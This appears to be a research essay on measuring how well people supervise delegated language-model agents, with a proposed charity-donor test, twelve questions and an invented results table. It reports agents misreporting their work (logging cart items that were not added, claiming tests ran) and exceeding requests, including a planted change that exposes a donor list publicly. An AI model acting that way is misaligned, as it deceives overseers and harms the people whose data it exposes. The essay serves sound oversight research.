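Traces are more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes in its trace that it couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and will estimate it, the user has a specific figure to check. If the trace doesn't mention an estimate, the user still can't be sure that the price came from the aquarium's website. A trace also can't prove that an action took place. An agent can write that it ran the tests when it didn't, so the user needs the log to confirm that they ran.

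Users also can't tell from a trace alone which of several stated reasons was decisive. If the trace lists a hotel's price, location and reviews, they don't know whether the agent would have chosen the same hotel at twice the price. They can find out by changing the price and running the agent again, provided the task is easy to repeat and has no lasting effects.

Traces are worth showing because they can contain information the user could not easily get elsewhere. For example, a finished spreadsheet gives only the aquarium's prices, but the trace may mention that one is an estimate. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment also recognised more of the correct answers with a trace than without one, which reduces needless rejection of good work.

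Bhambri and colleagues propose using reasoning traces only to help the model and giving users separately written explanations. This would spare users much tedious reading and remove any reason to train traces to please readers. Such training could make the traces less informative. But a separate explanation may be even less connected to what the model did, and the popular arguments in Palod and colleagues' study had no connection to it.

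A better compromise is a short summary that links each statement to the relevant passage of the trace, and links statements about actions to the log as well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no action in the log verifies. A user who saw this mark next to "all tests passed" would know to run the tests, without reading the 59 actions that came before.

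## Designing an awareness test for tasks delegated to language-model agents

People who give a language-model agent three hours of office work don't usually watch it as a pilot watches the instruments. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical user who hands over a task, gets on with the day and "is not watching, but can be asked". Eight of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and come back to review its work. Another participant found a run hard to pick up again unless they had checked it straight away.

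Users don't need to know what the agent is doing while they are away, but they do when they return and have to decide whether to let it continue. They can look up most facts, but only if they realise there is something to look up. If they are running several agents, they may also attribute a fact about one agent to another.

Delegation is easier to study than a patrol or a flight in one respect, because software can save the agent's exact state, log its actions and start any number of copies from the same point. Researchers can use these copies to answer questions about the agent's reasons and future actions.

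### How closely users supervise agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, although plans may also be wrong more often.

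In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures may not apply to people's own projects, because the testers had none of their own files at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. They also don't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and thought it couldn't matter in a test environment.

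Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default on several paid plans, so many users no longer get a permission prompt for each action. A test whose questions appear only with those prompts would miss these users.

People who check an agent's output carefully may still pay little attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of those 105, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. About half had intervened because the agent changed more than they had requested, which is a good reason to include questions about such changes in an awareness test.

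Users rarely interrupt agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interruptions per turn, meaning the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent, although experienced users were twice as likely to let the agent run without any approvals. In the real coding sessions of *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but objected to the result after about 46 per cent of their prompts. Users seem to correct an agent mainly after it has stopped.

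The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so most of these users were probably still at their desks. The figures are weak evidence about someone who has been away for an hour.

### What researchers have tried

The closest thing to an awareness test for users of these agents is an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-four students built a web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. They then took an unannounced 12-question test on their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The students who used the agent completed more of the game but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the test than those who used the chatbot.

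The questions covered which elements the code contained, what a piece of it was for and what would happen if it changed. To check that the wording didn't reveal the answers, Balepur and colleagues gave some of the questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students scored 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. No questions covered what the agent had done along the way or would do next, so the experiment tested understanding of the product rather than awareness of the agent.

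In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models, rather than human operators, could answer questions about a coding agent's work. They stopped the agent at four points in each of 37 tasks and wrote 4,799 usable questions about its failures, decisions, progress and remaining risks. A model scored 52.0 per cent when it read only the agent's reports, 73.6 per cent when it read everything that had appeared in the terminal, and 92.7 per cent when it read the full record.

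In one case the agent had found that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but it never explained this in its reports, so a user who relied on them would have had no reason to ask. People may do better or worse than the model, but the comparison shows how much a display can leave out, no matter how carefully someone reads it.

Li and colleagues recommend freeze probes to check whether people understand an agent's intentions, but did not run such a test. Researchers have tried some parts of the procedure below with language-model agents, and the table shows which. The other parts adapt older methods.

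| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions after work with an agent | Tried by Balepur and colleagues, about the code |
| Answers from logs and saved states | Tried by Xu and colleagues, with models as readers |
| A planted error or dangerous action | Tried several times, including by Anthropic |
| Reruns with one fact changed | Tried on agents, but not to score users' answers about them |
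| Repeated continuations as the key for predictions | Proposal |
| Questions when an absent user returns | Proposal |
| Timed look-up, and a group that gets no questions | Proposal, from older methods |

### A three-hour task and twelve questions

Suppose a charity's office manager gives an agent three lists of donors. The manager asks it in writing to merge the lists, remove duplicates, add up each donor's gifts for the year, write thank-you letters that state the totals, and email them. The files and email accounts are copies, so no real donor receives anything.

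Every participant supervises the same recorded run, played at its original speed, so the researcher can prepare the answers in advance. Participants do their own work while it plays. After 50 minutes, after an hour and 50 minutes, and just before the agent is due to send the letters, they receive a message to come back. If a participant changes the agent's instructions, a live copy of the agent takes over from that point. The researcher then takes the answers about the agent's state from that participant's log, but has to recalculate or drop the answers that depend on reruns.

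Participants should be people who do this kind of work, and the researcher should record how much they have used agents. In the user study for *Task-State Governance* (2026), 14 of 35 participants had never used an agent that operates ordinary software, or had tried one only once or twice. Their mistakes may come more from their inexperience with agents than from the quality of the display.

A task analysis of the manager's decisions might lead to these questions.

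| | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of these steps has the agent finished? | Log and files |
| 2 | Which donor list, if any, has it not used yet? | Log and files |
| 3 | Has it compared its totals with the bank records? | Log and files |
| 4 | Which of these files has it changed without being asked? | Copies from before and after |
| 5 | Who can open the merged donor list now? | Sharing settings |
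| 6 | Can it delete the original lists without asking you? | Trial on a copy |
| 7 | Can it email a donor without asking you? | Trial on a copy |
| 8 | Why did it match donors by email address and not by name? | Reruns with one fact changed |
| 9 | Would it still have used last year's letter if this year's had been in the folder? | Reruns with one fact changed |
| 10 | What comes next in its current plan? | Saved plan |
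| 11 | What is the next thing it will do that you can't undo? | Repeated continuations |
| 12 | What will it do about donors with no email address? | Repeated continuations |

Each participant answers four questions per return. Questions 4 and 5 always come at the last return. The other questions can rotate between participants as long as they make sense at that point in the task.

### Answers about state, changes and permissions

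Researchers can answer most questions about what the agent has done from its log, but the log is not always correct. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering a pizza logged three items as added to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the user believed the log. Researchers therefore have to check the log against the actual files, accounts and settings.

A single action in the log, such as running a script, may also change hundreds of files. To find changes outside the request, the researcher can compare a full copy of the working environment made before the task with one made at each return. Such changes can occur even when the result is right. In tests for *AgentSpy* (2026), a system that records what an agent does on a computer, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18 per cent of the tasks where every run passed.

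Two people who know the written request but haven't seen any participant's answers can classify each change as inside or outside the request, and the researcher can leave out changes they disagree about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) separates whether a task requires an action from whether the user would like the agent to do it unprompted. If the agent corrects some old addresses without being asked, the correction is outside the request even if the participant is glad of it. A separate question can record whether the participant approves.

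To test permissions, the researcher can have a copy of the agent try to delete a list and see whether the software blocks the attempt, asks the user or lets it through. If an automated check judges each action, the outcome may vary, so the researcher needs to repeat the trial. Anthropic's check blocks risky actions but goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Participants also need to know whether they are being asked if the agent *can* delete a list or if it will.

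The correct answers should include both "yes" and "no". When Yan let people set their own rules for an agent, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. If the charity's agent had to ask about everything, a participant who knew nothing about the settings could get full marks by assuming it always asks.

A paused copy of the agent can help draft the answers. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, such copies scored 93.6 per cent on questions about their own work. That is not accurate enough for an answer key, but the copies can help find facts a researcher might overlook.

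### Answers about reasons

The correct answer to question 8 comes from the what-if reruns described earlier, which start just before the agent chose how to match donors. The agent's own account can't be used for this because its reasoning trace may not reflect what determined the choice.

Suppose the agent wrote that it matched by email address because a note in the folder recommended this. It matches by email address in 38 of 40 reruns with nothing changed, 37 without the note, and 34 with a third of the email addresses removed. But the figure drops to 9 when the researcher makes the spelling of names consistent across the lists. The best answer to question 8 is therefore that the lists spelled names differently, and a participant who repeats the agent's explanation is wrong.

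Real reruns can be just as clear. In one comparison in *EnvOS* (2026), a record changed without notice while the agent was working. The agent failed all ten runs in which it did not see the record again, and passed all ten in which the final review page displayed it. A difference of seven runs against five could not have served as an answer key.

If the agent has already read the file, the old text remains in its context. The researcher then has to change both the file and the context, or go back to a point before the agent opened the file. Going back is cleaner, but some copies of the agent may then take a different route and never face the same choice.

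Either of two facts may also be enough on its own to produce the agent's behavior, so some reruns should change both. If no change makes a clear difference, the question has no defensible answer and should be removed from the test.

### Answers about what comes next

The correct answer to question 10, which is about the agent's plan, comes from the plan saved at the pause. For questions 11 and 12, which are about what the agent will do, the researcher can run 50 copies of the agent from the pause in a setting where their emails aren't delivered.

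Suppose emailing the donors is the first irreversible step in 46 of the 50 continuations, and deleting the original lists is first in the other four. "Emailing the donors" is then a fair answer to question 11. A participant who mentions the deletion has noticed something important, so it is worth keeping an open answer alongside the score.

Suppose that, of 50 copies of the agent, 27 list donors with no email address for the manager, 15 prepare printed letters for them and eight skip them. No single prediction is right, so it would be better to ask operators how likely the agent is to skip these donors, and score their answers by the distance from 16 per cent. With 50 copies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 8 to 29 per cent, so the scoring shouldn't distinguish between an answer of 10 per cent and one of 25. A sensible working rule is to ask for a single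 prediction only when at least 80 per cent of the copies do the same thing.

These answers depend on the exact model and settings. The researcher should finish the reruns before the provider updates the model, and repeat a few at the end of the study to check that the answers have not changed.

### When to ask

Questions asked at random times suit a soldier who is supposed to watch a robot. If a user has left an agent to work alone, the answers mostly show that the user was away. Such questions still make sense if the user is meant to monitor several agents continuously, or if the agent might do something irreversible before the user returns. In the second case, it is simpler to test whether an alert reaches the user in time.

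Asking questions at natural breaks is less disruptive. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred agents to check in at key milestones. But an agent usually summarises its work at a milestone, so scores there will overstate operators' understanding. The break also reveals that a stage has ended, which is part of what the questions are meant to test.

For delegated tasks, the best time to question users is when they return to the agent, because that is when they have to decide something. Questioning them before they see the screen would test what they remember from their last visit. It is more useful to let them read the display first, for as long as they like, as they normally would, and to record how long they take. The agent stays paused throughout the test. After reading, users decide whether to let the agent continue, change its instructions or stop it. The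 screen goes blank and the questions begin only after this decision, so the questions can't influence it.

When an operator oversees several agents, each question should specify one, such as "What is the agent that handles the invoices doing now?" Answers that are wrong for that agent but right for another are mix-ups and should be counted separately, because clearer labels might prevent them. In the questionnaire for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a system for running coding agents side by side, people rate statements such as "I knew what each agent was working on." Someone who has confused two agents without noticing will still rate that statement highly.

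### Answering from memory or with the screen

A closed-book test can fairly test facts that a manager wouldn't suspect and so wouldn't look up, such as the donor list being open to strangers. It is unfair to test facts that managers know they need and can easily find, such as the number of donors, because a manager who can look that up in ten seconds has little reason to remember it.

The researcher can test both what participants remember and what they can look up by asking the questions first from memory, then again with the screen visible and a limit of, say, 60 seconds each. In the second round, participants should be able to use everything they would have at work and to ask the agent. A participant who fails from memory but finds the answer quickly has a usable display and may need only a prompt to check it. If the participant also fails with the screen, the information is too hard to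 find or understand.

Before the study, a few careful readers should try to answer every question from each display with no time limit. If they can't, participants' wrong answers will reflect what the display leaves out, as happened with the reports in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

### A planted departure from the request

Between the second and third returns, the recorded agent changes the sharing settings so that anyone with the link can open the merged donor list. The change appears in both the log and the display. At the last return, the researcher notes whether the participant restricts access to the list again or stops the agent. The answers to questions 4 and 5 then show whether participants who did neither missed the change or saw it and did not act. Asking these questions earlier would draw participants' attention to changes outside the request.

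Yan's experiment shows why the planted departure must be one that people would object to. In a simulated day of email and travel tasks, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request. They approved those seven 40 per cent of the time, although each prompt described the action in plain language. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, whereas only seven approved a public post that the user was travelling. Many people probably understood the call and were happy with it. The departure should be one that nearly everyone in a pilot study wants to reverse after reading a plain description of it.

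The safest design gives each participant only one departure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. These small samples suggest that a recent failure makes people check more carefully for a while. The success rate also rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen their first results.

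Questions can have the same effect as failures, so a separate group should do the whole task with the same returns and the same planted departure but no questions until after the last decision. If this group catches the departure less often than the groups questioned during the task, the questions have been acting as training. The answers from the first return are the least affected by this training, so the researcher should report them separately.

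### Comparing two displays

The numbers in this example are invented. One display lists the agent's steps in order. The other is a change summary, which separates the agent's changes into those the user requested and those they didn't, and names the next irreversible step. Forty people use each display and answer questions at every return. Another 40 per display answer questions only after the last decision. At the second return, the run also includes a harmless change, a temporary folder, to show how readily people intervene when they don't need to.

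| | Step list | Change summary |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score on the 12 questions | 55% | 65% |
| Total reading time over three returns | 9 min | 6 min |
| Median time to look up an answer | 41 s | 24 s |
| Accepted the open donor list | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stopped the agent over the harmless folder | 4 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Accepted the open list, no earlier questions | 27 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

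The summary looks better on the first four rows. If scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gain runs from about 2 to 18. Most of the gain comes from questions about changes outside the request, where scores rise from 30 to 75 per cent, and some comes from predictions, where they rise from 68 to 80. Scores on questions about the agent's reasons are 42 per cent with the step list and 39 with the summary, so the summary has not helped people understand why the agent acts as it does.

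False acceptance fell from 60 per cent with the step list to 45 per cent with the summary, but with 40 people per display, the confidence interval for the change runs from a 37-point fall to a 7-point rise. People who saw the summary also stopped the agent more often over the harmless folder. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these two rates, was 1.03 for the step list and 1.06 for the summary. The summary may have made people more willing to intervene without making them better at telling a dangerous change from a harmless one.

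The answers to question 5 help explain this. Of the people who knew that the donor list was open, 12 of 13 acted when given the step list, but only 20 of 30 acted when given the summary. People who find a fact in a long list may already be more suspicious, or the summary may have made the change look routine. Of the 18 who accepted the change with the summary, ten knew about it. A line explaining that strangers can now read donors' names and gifts might help those ten, and the researcher could test that next.

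In the bottom row, people who had faced no questions did almost equally well with the two displays. The questions may have taught the other participants to read the part of the summary that lists unrequested changes. If so, the summary would do little good in an office where nobody asks such questions, but groups of 40 are too small to be sure.

The researcher would need about 173 people per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall in false acceptance from 60 to 45 per cent, but only about 52 per display to detect the difference in scores. A study planned around the scores will therefore usually be too small to show whether the display changes what people do. The larger study is less expensive than it sounds if the researcher pays participants only for the returns, because they spend most of the three hours on their own work.

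### Signs that a test has failed

The researcher can check for most of these problems in a pilot study.

- People who have read only the request answer as well as people who supervised the agent.
- A careful reader with the full log can't answer a question. Xu and colleagues dropped 54 questions because a reader with the full record got no credit on them.
- A second batch of reruns gives a different answer to a question about reasons or predictions.
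- Participants dispute that the planted change was outside the request, or say they would have wanted it.
- Almost everyone catches the planted change, or almost nobody does, so it can't separate the displays.
- Participants guess that the researcher planted the change. Asking them at the end what they thought the study was about will usually reveal this.
- After the first set of questions, participants start opening the pages that would have answered them, while people in the unquestioned group don't.
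- People know about the change, object to it and still do nothing. They may not have found the control for reversing it, or may have assumed that nothing in a study has consequences.
- Scores from memory are as high as scores with the screen visible, and the answers contain exact figures that nobody would normally remember. Some participants have probably kept a second window open.
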